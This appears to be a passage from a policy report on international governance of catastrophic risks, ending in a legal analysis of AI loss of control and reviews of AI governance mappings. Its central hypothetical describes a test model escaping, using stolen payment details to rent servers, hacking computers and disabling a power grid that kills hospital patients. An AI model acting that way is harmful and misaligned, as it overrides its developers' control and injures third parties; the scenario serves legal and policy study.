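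Many organisations were willing to help internally displaced people. UNICEF looked after children, the World Food Programme brought food, the Red Cross worked in war zones, and UNHCR helped when the Secretary-General or another UN organ asked it to. From the 1990s the UN called this the "collaborative approach". Every agency shared the task, with an emergency relief coordinator in New York to bring them together. But each could decline work that did not suit its mandate or budget, and the work they most often left undone was protecting people from violence and running camps. Prominent critics of the arrangement included Richard Holbrooke, then the American ambassador to the UN, who urged in 2000 that UNHCR take over responsibility for internally displaced people.

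The war in Darfur exposed the problem on a large scale. Aid reached the camps slowly in 2004, and the agencies were still short of staff to run the camps and protect the people in them. Jan Egeland, the UN's relief coordinator, commissioned a review of the whole humanitarian system, and in 2005 the main aid agencies agreed to a reform. They divided relief work into "clusters", such as health, shelter and water, and named a lead agency for each. UNHCR became the lead for protection, shelter and camp management for people displaced by conflict. Other agencies kept their mandates, and the reform required no treaty or new organisation.

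Its most original feature was the *provider of last resort*. If an urgent need goes unmet, the lead agency must first call on its partners to meet it and, if they cannot, be ready to meet it itself. A lead agency can no longer reply that the work was someone else's responsibility, and the relief coordinator knows which agency to ask for an explanation.

The agencies' 2006 guidance made this commitment depend on access, security and funding. A lead agency that cannot reach a besieged town or raise the money has not broken the commitment, but it must keep pressing for access and funds. These exceptions cover many of the cases where displaced people most need a last resort. But the agencies would probably not have agreed without them, since no lead agency can force its way past an army or spend money that donors have not given.

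Two independent evaluations, in 2007 and 2010, found real but uneven progress. The 2007 evaluation found that agencies had become better at finding and filling gaps, but that holding lead agencies to account had improved much less. The 2010 evaluation found that aid covered more needs in several fields and that leadership had become more predictable. But the clusters had largely excluded local and national organisations, and many spent too much time on meetings and procedure. Both evaluations dealt mainly with how agencies worked together. Neither could show how many lives the reform had saved, because nobody knows how the same emergencies would have gone without it.

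There is still no worldwide treaty on internal displacement. The UN's Guiding Principles on Internal Displacement, published in 1998, are not binding, and the African Union's 2009 convention applies only to the states that have joined it.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. The method most often proposed is to spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere. One government, or a small group of them, could probably afford it. Everyone would live with the effects, which might include changes in rainfall in distant regions and rapid warming if the spraying suddenly stopped.

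A 1976 treaty bans the hostile use of techniques that modify the environment, but its preamble describes peaceful uses favorably. In 2010, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity called for no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, except small, controlled experiments, until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. Rhodes and Kemp point out that this decision is not binding and that the United States, a likely developer of the technology, is not a party to the convention. States also have a general duty not to cause serious harm across borders, but Rhodes and Kemp doubt that it would deter anyone.

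Switzerland has twice tried to put geoengineering on the agenda of the UN Environment Assembly, where all UN members discuss environmental policy. In 2019 it proposed that the UN's environment programme assess geoengineering technologies and how to govern them, but withdrew the text after the United States and Saudi Arabia objected. In 2024 it proposed an expert group on solar geoengineering. Many African states, and some from Latin America and the Pacific, wanted a firmer stand against using the technology and feared that a study would make it respectable. Other governments preferred to leave the science to the UN's climate panel, and Switzerland withdrew this proposal too.

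Neither draft would have given anyone power over geoengineering. States could not agree even to let a UN body study it, partly because they saw the choice of body as a step towards or away from deployment. Governments know that no international body is responsible for the risk, and some prefer this to having one that might allow geoengineering they want banned or ban geoengineering they may later want to use.

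Small provocations have led to national rather than international action. In 2022 an American start-up released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate, but Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments.

### Super-volcanic eruptions

A super-volcanic eruption could darken the sky enough to ruin harvests around the world. According to Rhodes and Kemp, one happens roughly every 17,000 years, compared with about once in several hundred thousand years for a globally catastrophic asteroid impact. In their survey, they nevertheless found no global organisation with a mandate to manage volcanic risk and no common international scale of alert levels.

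Most international work on volcanic risk happens in scientific associations. One of them links 80 observatories in 33 countries, but some dangerous volcanoes lack adequate monitoring. Volcanologists are also less open with their data than asteroid observers. A database of volcanic unrest lets contributors withhold new data for two years, Rhodes and Kemp report, whereas the Minor Planet Center usually publishes asteroid observations within a day. UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural organisation, mentions super-eruptions in the description of its geological hazards programme, but Rhodes and Kemp found no sign that the programme had worked on them.

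Airlines are much better protected against volcanic ash than the world is against a global crop failure. Nine centres around the world track ash and warn aircraft to avoid it. Governments set them up in the 1990s, after eruptions in Indonesia in 1982 and Alaska in 1989 each produced ash that stopped all the engines of a passenger jet. Both crews restarted the engines and landed. Aviation already had an international organisation, standard procedures and an industry with an obvious interest in paying for forecasts. Nobody has a comparable interest in preparing for a crop failure that will probably not happen in their lifetime.

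Super-eruptions may be too narrow a category. Sundaram and Mani cite research suggesting that a smaller eruption could have global effects if it happened near a concentration of shipping lanes and submarine cables. An international owner of volcanic risk would have to watch such places as well as the few volcanoes capable of a super-eruption. Since nobody can prevent an eruption, the owner's most useful work would be on monitoring and food supplies. Much of the work on food supplies would apply to other disasters too.

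### What brought about an assignment

| Risk | Event that prompted change | Who received the task | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | None for the design; Chelyabinsk shortly before adoption | Two new groups under a UN committee | Warn and advise |
| Nuclear accidents | Chernobyl | The IAEA, an existing agency | Pass on reports and arrange help on request |
| Internal displacement | Darfur, after years of criticism | Existing aid agencies | Coordinate, and fill gaps if access and funds allow |
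| Solar geoengineering | None of sufficient size | No one | – |
| Super-volcanic eruption | None in modern times | No one | – |

Many people who work on these problems think that governments act only after a disaster. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 officials and others concerned with the governance of AI or biotechnology, several of whom took this view. The researchers found the interviewees through existing contacts and recommendations. The interviews show that the belief exists in these circles, but not that it is correct.

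The five cases support a weaker version of the claim that nothing happens until people get hurt. Chernobyl clearly produced the nuclear conventions, and Darfur pushed aid agencies into reforms they had long avoided. The two risks without an owner have not yet caused a disaster that focused governments' attention. But the asteroid experts designed their system before Chelyabinsk, which contradicts the stronger claim. A shock also seems to help most when a proposal is ready. In all three successful cases, someone had worked on the problem before the event. The IAEA had its guidelines, the action team had its report, and critics of the collaborative approach had been asking for a single responsible agency for years.

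Even a very large shock may lead to slow and limited change. When COVID-19 emerged, pandemic risk already had an international owner, the World Health Organization, and binding health regulations. Negotiators still needed more than three years to finish a draft of a new pandemic agreement, according to Sundaram and Mani.

States relied mostly on institutions they already had. The IAEA and the aid agencies took on more work, and even the two asteroid groups are networks of existing observatories and space agencies. This kept costs down and avoided disputes over founding a new organisation. It also left the bodies responsible for these risks dependent on the same members and donors as before.

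None of these bodies gained authority over the governments whose decisions matter most. The IAEA cannot make a state admit to an accident, UNHCR cannot enter a country against its government's will, and SMPAG cannot order a launch. In the asteroid case, the experts proposed an oversight body, but the plan that states adopted did not include it. Modest powers probably made agreement easier, but these cases don't prove it, because states never voted on both a strong and a weak version of the same mandate.

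Five selected cases cannot show how often a risk without an international owner gets one. The three successes are well known partly because they produced results, and proposals that failed quietly are harder to find. A few cases can still disprove a sweeping claim. The nuclear conventions show that states can assign a function quickly without founding a new agency, and the asteroid network shows that they can prepare a warning system before a catastrophe. These cases do not establish whether either arrangement has made a catastrophe less likely, since asteroid 2024 YR4, for example, would have missed the Earth with or without the warning.

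The cases also differ in ways that limit what they can teach about AI. Nobody builds asteroids or profits from them, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact from observations that anyone with a good telescope can check. After a nuclear accident, the government that knows the most may also have the strongest reason to conceal it. With geoengineering, states disagree about whether anyone should develop the technology at all. Loss of control over AI is more like a nuclear accident or geoengineering than an asteroid impact. A company may be the first to see the warning signs in its own laboratory, and an international body would have no agreed way to calculate whether the risk had passed 1%.

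## Why loss of control fits no existing category of international law

The complaint that international law has no rule on loss of control can mean that states have written no treaty for the problem, which appears to be true. It can also mean that no existing rule applies, which is false if a general duty covers the case. Negligence law, for example, lets a person injured by a falling piano sue even though no statute mentions pianos. A state whose laboratory causes a disaster abroad has done nothing unlawful if no rule applies, but if only a dedicated rule is missing, it may already be in breach of a general duty, and the dispute is about what it should have done.

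A hypothetical case helps distinguish these claims. A private company in state A is testing a new model on routine office work, without government money or contracts. State A has laws against hacking and unsafe products but none on frontier AI. For two weeks, the company's engineers see the model try to connect to outside computers, and they tell nobody. The model then escapes, rents servers in state B with stolen payment details, and breaks into a university's machines in state C. While acquiring more computing power, it disables the control systems of an electricity company in state D. Hospital patients in D die, transformers burn out, and a bank loses its records. Nobody instructed the model to do any of this. After three days, technicians in B and C shut down the last copies.

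### Rules that need a weapon or a culprit

Arms-control treaties restrict particular weapons or hostile purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, permits toxic chemicals for industry and medicine in amounts suited to those uses. The company built its model for office work, so the model does not count as a weapon under such treaties, even though it did as much damage as one. A future agreement on autonomous weapons would exclude the model for the same reason. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) proposes that states prohibit "uncontainable" AI as well as weaponised AI. Such a ban could cover the company's model whatever its purpose, but states have not adopted one.

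The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, but that prohibition does not apply here because no state deployed the system. D's complaint is stronger on the effects. In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, judged armed attacks by their "scale and effects". Marques, who researches law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, reports that Australia, Estonia, France and the United States assess cyber operations mainly by their consequences. Deaths and burnt-out transformers could meet that test, and on his view D would not have to show that anyone intended them. However, his argument assumes that a state deployed the system.

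If D bombed the data centre in A, D might itself be using force unlawfully. Some governments claim a right to strike private attackers whose host state is unwilling or unable to stop them, but others reject this claim. The Security Council has more freedom because it can act on a threat to the peace without identifying a wrongdoer. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa such a threat. It could make the same declaration in D's case, but it has no duty to.

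Criminal law requires a guilty person. The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, and its statute normally requires intent and knowledge. Treaties on terrorist bombings and terrorist financing also deal with deliberate acts, and the UN's 2024 cybercrime convention provides for states to punish people who intentionally break into computers. The engineers in A were careless at worst. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) recounts the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's argument that harm from autonomous weapons calls for a regime of state responsibility because no individual acts with the necessary intent. Her point about intent applies to A, but state responsibility is harder to apply because a state fields its own weapons and no state fielded this model.

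National law may reach further. One American hacking offence covers intentionally accessing a computer and recklessly causing damage. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), a US law firm, a prosecutor could argue that it is reckless to turn off a very capable model's safeguards and task it with exploiting software flaws. No court has yet ruled on how the statute applies to frontier models. The firm cites Robert Morris, a student whose self-spreading program slowed or crashed thousands of computers in 1988. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended to access the computers, even though he had not intended to damage them. The company in A intended neither the access nor the damage.

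### Liability, disaster relief and the Council of Europe's treaty

Some treaties impose liability without fault. Under the 1972 convention on damage by space objects, the state that launches an object pays for the harm it does on the ground, even if a private firm operated it and everyone took care. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. The invented case shares most of the convention's elements, including a private operator, an accident and a victim abroad, but the convention does not cover it because no space object is involved.

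Nuclear liability treaties make the plant's operator alone liable, generally with compulsory insurance and often with a cap on claims. They apply only to nuclear incidents, and D did not have one. If the power failure had caused one, people harmed by radiation would have had to claim against a utility in D, not against the AI company.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, considers liability without fault and pooled compensation funds as models for AI. In Tran's account, one obstacle is that governments would have to justify using public money to underwrite a private technology. States would also have to agree on the models first, because although a court can interpret a vague duty generously, it cannot read "space object" to include software on a rented server.

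Disaster law has the advantage of applying regardless of who or what caused the harm. In 2016 the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, completed draft articles that define a disaster by its effects, such as widespread loss of life and serious disruption of society. In December 2024 the General Assembly decided to negotiate a treaty based on these articles by the end of 2027. D's emergency might well qualify as a disaster, but the heaviest duties fall on D, which must protect the people on its territory and seek outside help if it cannot cope. The articles also call for every state to reduce the risk of disasters, but they do not specify what A should do about an AI laboratory.

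The Council of Europe's convention is specifically about AI. If A has ratified it, A must address the risks from AI activities by companies that do not act for public bodies, but it can choose its own measures. The convention does not cover national defence, and A may exempt activities that protect its national security. The convention also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

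The company was still testing, so the research exemption appears to protect it. D could answer that a test from which a model can escape is the kind that interferes with human rights. Even if D won that point, A could still choose its own measures. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, add that the convention does not specifically address existential risk. The convention provides for a conference of the parties but creates no international inspectorate or court. It takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and then only for those that ratify. The United States and Britain signed it in September 2024, but signing alone did not commit them to its rules.

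### Whose conduct was it?

If no special regime applies, D can turn to the general law of state responsibility, which determines when a state has broken an obligation and must make amends. Its main text is a set of articles by the International Law Commission (2001). A is responsible for the break-ins themselves only if they count as A's own conduct.

Article 4 attributes the conduct of state organs, such as ministries and armies, to the state, but the company is not a state organ. Article 8 does the same for private persons who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, and the ICJ has interpreted control strictly. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports that in the Nicaragua case even financing, organising and equipping a group, selecting its targets and planning an operation as a whole was not enough for attribution. A's government did none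 of this, and a subsidy to the company would probably not have made the company's conduct attributable to A.

More fundamentally, Boutin (2022) argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that attribution presupposes human conduct. A post on Verfassungsblog (2024), a forum for constitutional and international lawyers, calls the articles "anthropocentric".

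If the laboratory had belonged to A's army, attribution would be simple according to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, because the army is an organ of the state and it does not matter who or what carried out the action. Boutin reaches the same result by tracing the harm to the people who decided to deploy the system. She also considers whether lawyers could treat a highly autonomous system as itself an agent of the state, but finds this problematic because it would imply that the system has some legal or moral standing. She concludes that there is no gap in state responsibility for military AI.

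If the laboratory is private, however, A's responsibility must rest on something that A itself did or failed to do, because no state is directly responsible for what AI agents do. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, written by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, concedes this even though it argues that existing law already does much to govern AI agents.

### Due diligence and the no-harm rule

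*Due diligence* is a state's duty under international law to take reasonable measures to prevent serious harm to others that originates in its territory. It is the standard of care under the no-harm rule, which forbids states to let activities on their territory cause such harm abroad.

In the classic case, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known of the minefield and gave no warning. The Court held that a state must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of other states. This helps D considerably, because D has to show what A knew and failed to do, but not that a human being, let alone a government, attacked its electricity company.

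In Boutin's account, a state is not responsible for the conduct of private companies as such, but it may be responsible for the effects if it failed to take the necessary preventive measures. Just Security says that international law "arguably" imposes a duty of care that covers malfunctions as well as misuse, and protects companies and individuals abroad as well as states. The qualification is fair, because states disagree about whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace. The Netherlands and France accept it as a binding rule, but Britain stated in 2021 that state practice had not yet established one, and the UN's norms for state behaviour online present a similar commitment as voluntary.

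#### What A had to know

A's government knew nothing of the escape as it happened. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court refused to infer knowledge from Albania's control of its territory alone. It relied on Albania's close watch on the strait and on expert evidence that coastal lookouts would have noticed minelaying. Lookouts could not see a model leave a data centre. The company had seen warning signs for two weeks, but the law does not automatically treat a company's knowledge as the government's. On a narrow reading, A's duty to stop the model and warn others began only when someone told the government what had happened.

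A's duty to regulate the laboratory could have begun much earlier, because it depends on knowing that such an accident is possible. The International Law Commission's separate articles on hazardous activities (2001) set an objective test, based on what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known. The company's underestimating the danger therefore does not excuse A. A must also keep looking for activities that carry such a risk, and an activity can become risky after it has begun. The commentary to the articles gives the example of a structure in which scientists discover an inherent weakness. AI testing that looked harmless in 2022 might not have looked so in late 2026, after agents had broken out of several companies' tests.

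The articles apply to a high probability of significant harm and to a low probability of disastrous harm. The test is the combined effect of probability and magnitude, for which the Commission gives no figures. The weak experimental evidence on loss of control therefore does not by itself take A outside the articles, because a small chance could be enough if the worst plausible outcome is disastrous. A would reply that it faced only a remote chance of moderate damage, which the commentary excludes.

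An earlier draft by the International Law Commission had an optional clause for activities that carried no such risk but still caused harm. The 2001 text omits the clause, and its commentary confirms that the state of origin generally does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences. If nobody could have predicted the model's behaviour, D has no claim on this basis, however great its losses.

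Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle, under which states should not postpone protective measures merely because the science is uncertain, is a general principle of international law. They argue that this principle, together with the human right to life, obliges states to regulate AI even though no one can quantify the chance of extinction. They answer the objection that precaution stifles useful technology by citing Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the principle who nonetheless accepts a large margin of safety where a potential catastrophe has no calculable probability.

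Sunstein's concession supports precaution as sensible policy, but it does not show that states have accepted it as a legal duty for every technology. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope. D's safer argument is ordinary due diligence, which also covers improbable disasters.

#### What counts as reasonable care

Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, so A must make its best efforts to prevent models from escaping but does not guarantee that none ever will. It cannot judge those efforts only by its own habits, as the *Alabama* arbitration established in 1872. An English shipyard had built this warship for the Confederacy during the American Civil War, and the United States blamed Britain for letting it sail. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments usually take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators replied that this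 ignored a neutral state's duty to amend its laws when they were insufficient. A therefore cannot defend itself by saying that its laws gave it no power over the company.

The closest historical parallel to the invented case may be the 1986 warehouse fire at the chemical company Sandoz, near Basel. Water used to fight the fire carried pesticides into the Rhine and poisoned the river far downstream. According to the International Law Commission, the Swiss government acknowledged a lack of due diligence in not preventing the accident through adequate regulation of the industry. As in A, a private company was doing lawful business, and nobody wanted the accident.

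The ICJ explained the duty in more detail in *Pulp Mills*, its 2010 judgment on a plant that Uruguay had authorised on a river it shares with Argentina. A state must adopt appropriate rules, enforce them with some vigilance and supervise private operators. If a planned industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border, the state must ensure that an environmental impact assessment is done first. The Court left each state to decide what the assessment must contain.

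| Element of reasonable care | Main authority | State A's record |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate laws | *Alabama*; the Sandoz fire | No law on frontier AI |
| Enforcement and supervision of private companies | *Pulp Mills* | No supervision of AI laboratories |
| Assessment before a hazardous activity begins | *Pulp Mills* | The government never asked for one |
| Warning to states in danger | Corfu Channel; the 2001 articles on hazardous activities | None, because A did not know |

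State A looks careless on these facts, but it could plausibly reply that it did as much as most governments. The International Law Commission expects states to write accepted international standards into their laws, and uses those standards as the reference point for judging whether a state did enough. A government that licenses a nuclear reactor can look up such standards. For frontier AI, it would find the EU's Code of Practice, which State A never joined, and a voluntary code from the G7.

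The ICJ's unanimous advisory opinion on climate change, issued in July 2025, shows how far the duty can extend. The judges described the standard of due diligence for the climate as stringent, and held that a state may commit a wrongful act by failing to regulate emissions from private companies. They also held that a state can be responsible even when many others have contributed to the damage. But the opinion concerns the environment, and the Court could draw on decades of reports by the UN's climate panel and on treaties that contain a temperature goal. Loss of control has no similar body of evidence or agreed target, so D could use the opinion only as an analogy.

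B and C also have duties to D. Neither could have known much before the break-ins, but once D has warned them, they must do what they reasonably can. The law requires less of a country with a small cyber-emergency team than of a rich one. *From Compute to Coercion*, a conference paper about hostile operations that fall short of war, suggests that states could implement due diligence by requiring cloud companies to identify customers, preserve records, report certain high-risk activity and suspend access in defined cases. A check on customers in B might have exposed the stolen payment details.

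#### Physical consequences

The 2001 articles on hazardous activities cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The International Law Commission added this limit to exclude damage from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. According to its commentary, the activity must have a physical quality, and the harm must follow from that quality through the laws of nature, not from a later policy decision. An ammunition depot is therefore covered for the risk of an accidental explosion, but not for the risk that a government will fire the ammunition in a war.

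It is unclear which side of this line the escaped model falls on. The deaths and the burnt-out transformers are physical harm. A could object that software has no explosive or poisonous quality, and that the damage depended on how D's electricity company had set up its controls. D could answer that servers and electrical signals are physical, and that no human decision came between the escape and the fires. D's reading fits the Commission's purpose better, since a runaway program has little in common with an interest-rate policy. D has a weaker claim for the bank's lost records, because it would have to show that destroying data is damage to property and that the loss is physical in the required sense.

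Even if D lost this argument, it could still win the case. The Commission limited its articles to keep the project manageable. The duty in the Corfu Channel judgment is older than the articles and contains no such test, although the harm in that case was physical. The ICJ has never ruled on whether the duty extends to damage caused by autonomous software.

### Whether states need new law

Many lawyers conclude that new law is unnecessary. Boutin considers it misleading to call AI unregulated and would first explore how existing norms apply. Marques denies that AI creates a legal vacuum. According to Just Security, the foundations already exist, and governments need to implement them and adapt them to particular uses. This view has a practical advantage because general duties already bind the United States and China, so nobody has to persuade either of them to join a treaty. These duties can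 also cover accidents that a treaty's drafters would not have foreseen. States would only have to specify what reasonable care means for a frontier laboratory, and they could begin with guidelines.

Critics of the existing law often accept these duties but doubt that they work in time. Sayapin, in *International Law for a Fragile World*, argues that the law still focuses on individual decisions by identifiable actors, whereas technological risk arises from systems that no single actor controls. He wants due diligence to become a continuous duty to anticipate and manage risk. The 2001 commentary already includes part of this duty, since it requires states to keep looking for hazardous activities. The larger problem is applying the principle, because nobody has the task of telling A in advance that its laws are inadequate.

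A year before the accident, D's ministers might suspect that A's laboratories are careless. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), they can ask A to consult them and to comply with its duty of prevention, but they cannot veto the company's work. If the two governments fail to settle the dispute, either can ask for an impartial fact-finding commission. However, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023), by the Commission's former special rapporteur on the subject, reports that the General Assembly only took note of the articles. D can insist on them only as far as they reflect customary law, and A may deny that the fact-finding procedure does. Since no one would be entitled to inspect the laboratory, D would depend on what the company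 chose to publish.

After the accident, the ICJ could hear D's case against A only if A consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction. D would also have to prove what happened inside a foreign company. In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina failed to prove that the plant had polluted the river, though it won on Uruguay's failure to inform it properly. The *Corfu Channel* judgment, however, allows claimants to rely more freely on inference when the evidence lies in territory that the other state controls.

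The victims could sue the company themselves. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that in the United States such suits would most likely depend on whether the company had failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Two weeks of warning signs would help a hospital in D to show this. But Tran points out that in a cross-border case it may be unclear which court has jurisdiction, and that compensation standards and the capacity of courts vary greatly between countries. In 2006 the International Law Commission adopted principles recommending prompt compensation without proof of fault. They are not binding either, and they have the same scope as the Commission's articles on prevention, so the dispute over physical consequences would arise again.

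Druzin and colleagues hope that human rights courts can fill the gap, because these courts already have jurisdiction and climate campaigners have used them. The patients' families would have to show that people in D were within A's jurisdiction under human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a similar argument in 2024, when young people in Portugal complained about the emissions of 32 other countries. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights was more receptive in a 2017 advisory opinion. Neither the United States nor China has accepted either court's jurisdiction. The families also could not rely on human rights law against the company directly because, as Druzin and colleagues accept, it does not yet bind private businesses.

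A duty can matter even if no court enforces it. Switzerland acknowledged its failure over the Sandoz fire in its dealings with West Germany, and Britain paid the United States $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other ships. But both responses came after the harm, and other cases took far longer to resolve. The ICJ ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 in the Corfu Channel case in 1949, but the two countries settled only in the 1990s. A government that expects to pay late, or never, has little reason to impose costs on a valuable industry now. After a strict loss of control, there might also be nobody left to bring a claim.

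Chesterman therefore proposes red lines and an international agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to help enforce them. One can accept his diagnosis without accepting the agency. Existing law is probably enough to establish after the accident that A acted wrongfully, at least for the deaths and the physical damage. It does much less to prevent the accident, because A has no detailed standard to follow and no outside body checks its work.

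States could reduce the uncertainty without a treaty by asking the ICJ for an advisory opinion on AI, as the General Assembly did on climate change in 2023. The judges could clarify whether damage caused by runaway software legally counts as having physical consequences, and how closely a host state must supervise private laboratories. Their opinion would not be binding, and governments would still have to turn it into technical requirements that engineers could follow.

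## What reviews of existing institutions have found

Since 2019, several researchers and official bodies have reviewed the institutions that govern AI, or catastrophic risks in general, for gaps. They broadly agree that enforcement and joint emergency response are weak. They seem to disagree about loss of control, which belongs to the best-covered group of risks in one review and to the most neglected part of international AI law in another. Much of the disagreement arises because the reviewers counted different things as coverage.

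### The view in 2019 and 2024

Rhodes and Kemp examined how well international institutions cover eight hazards and two drivers that make catastrophes more likely. The hazards include AI, nuclear war and "unknown risks", and one of the drivers is ecological collapse. For each hazard, they mapped the main treaties, organisations and expert networks, then summarised the coverage, the gaps and the issues that need attention. They gave no scores, and they call their maps representative rather than exhaustive.

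Rhodes and Kemp's verdict on AI depended mostly on institutions' mandates. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, was already holding yearly summits on AI, and lawyers could argue that its remit extends to many AI systems. Rhodes and Kemp thought such an extension politically unlikely, since states had resisted the agency's attempts to take on internet governance. The International Organization for Standardization had a committee on AI standards but no authority to deal with the problems on its own. For machine intelligence at or above the human level, that left company self-regulation and the work of expert groups, and a 2017 survey they cite found that only 15 of 45 projects aiming at such AI were directly involved in safety research. They therefore called its development "ungoverned".

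Some of this has changed. The EU's obligations for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The chair of a conference there the same month issued a statement calling for international crisis-management mechanisms, but the statement did not create any. Outside the EU, no international body has gained authority over laboratories, so the 2019 conclusion still largely holds for American and Chinese companies when they build models for domestic use.

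In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body of experts concluded that none of the hundreds of existing guides, frameworks and principles was both truly global in reach and comprehensive in coverage. It described three kinds of gap. Many states had no part in the talks (representation), the initiatives did not fit together (coordination), and commitments did not reliably lead to action (implementation).

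The best-known figures concern representation. The advisory body chose seven initiatives from outside the UN, such as the AI principles that the OECD and the G20 adopted in 2019, and counted how many each country had joined. According to slides published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, seven countries had joined all seven initiatives, another seven had joined five or six, and 118 had joined none. Those 118 included nine of the 60 leading AI nations. A country counted as having joined if it had co-signed the relevant document, and membership of the EU or the African Union was not enough.

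Both ends of this distribution depend on which documents were in the sample. The seven countries at the top are the members of the G7, and one document was a statement by G7 ministers, so no other country could have reached seven. At the other end, the sample left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions, both adopted without a vote. If joining that consensus counted, no country would be at zero.

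The count is a fair measure of which countries took part in initiatives outside the UN, but a poor guide to catastrophic risk. The United States took part in all seven, yet no international body has the authority to inspect its AI laboratories.

The UN's new panel and Dialogue grew out of the advisory body's recommendations, according to the World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025). With the Dialogue open to every member state, they have done more about representation than about implementation.

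### What the documents mention

In April 2026 a single analyst scored 21 prominent instruments against 29 kinds of AI risk. The instruments included the EU's AI Act, the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the safety policies of leading AI companies. An instrument scored 0 for a risk it did not mention, 1 for a mention without operative provisions, 2 for specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 for provisions backed by audits, penalties, licences or an oversight body. The average score across all 609 instrument-risk pairs was 0.64.

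The analyst also grouped the risks into eight domains. "Alignment and control", the domain closest to loss of control, had the highest average score, but at 1.04 this was still little more than a mention. Economic risks had the lowest, at 0.30. Enforcement backed the provisions in only 2% of the pairs of instrument and domain. Eleven of the 29 risks, including monitoring models for deception and coordinating a response to a crisis, scored close to zero across all the instruments.

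The average can mislead anyone looking for coverage gaps. If one treaty governed a risk perfectly and the other 20 instruments did not address it, the risk would average only 3/21, or 0.14. If all 21 instruments mentioned a risk in their preambles and contained nothing else about it, the risk would average 1.00, even though no one was responsible for it. The figure of 0.64 therefore measures how widely drafters have spread their attention. To find out whether anyone governs a risk, one would need to check the highest score any instrument gets for it, and then which developers that instrument covers.

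CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents by the risks they cover. The documents came from AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, regulations and standards. The researchers chose the model after testing five language models on six documents and comparing the results with the judgements of six human reviewers. In this pilot, the risks with the most coverage were governance failure, attacks on AI systems, and lack of transparency. Those with the least were the welfare of AI systems, risks from several AI agents acting together, and the devaluation of human work and culture.

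An update, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), extended the work to more than 1,000 documents. The researchers no longer stand by one of the pilot's main findings, the high rank of "governance failure". In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, they explain that the model applied that category too unreliably for the ranking to be trusted. More generally, they warn that the model tends to find coverage wherever a document uses the language of governance. They tested the method on only six documents before using it to classify more than 1,000, and they say a systematic validation study is still under way.

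Most of the archive's documents come from the United States, mainly from the federal government, and many are only proposals. According to one account of *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 44% of the texts classed as binding law are in force, 43% are defunct and 12% are still proposals. A bill that failed in Congress can therefore count as much as the AI Act unless the reader filters the results by legal status, which MIT's charts allow.

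The risk category in MIT's taxonomy nearest to loss of control is AI that pursues its own goals against human ones. It is among neither the most covered risks nor the least covered in the mapping. The mapping therefore does not support the claim that legislators ignore this risk, nor can it show that they have addressed it effectively.

### Company promises

In the April 2026 scoring, company safety policies received the highest marks. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's each averaged 2.3 on alignment and control, while the AI Act averaged 1.3. On security and conflict, Anthropic's policy scored 2.3, OpenAI's 2.0 and the AI Act 0.5.

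The analyst did not infer from this that companies govern AI better than the EU does, because the policies are voluntary. The published average of 2.3 is also inconsistent with the analyst's statement that no company policy scored 3 for any risk, since whole-number scores of 2 or less cannot average 2.3. The policies scored badly on risks that the companies may contribute to. On economic risks, for example, Anthropic's policy scored 0.3 and DeepMind's 0.0. The high scores for technical safety may give the impression that someone is managing AI risk as a whole.

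These scores are higher for more detailed documents. A laboratory can describe at length the tests it runs on its models, whereas a law has to cover many companies and leaves much of the detail to standards and codes. The result could change considerably depending on whether a scorer treats the AI Act and its Code of Practice, which covers loss of control, as one instrument or two.

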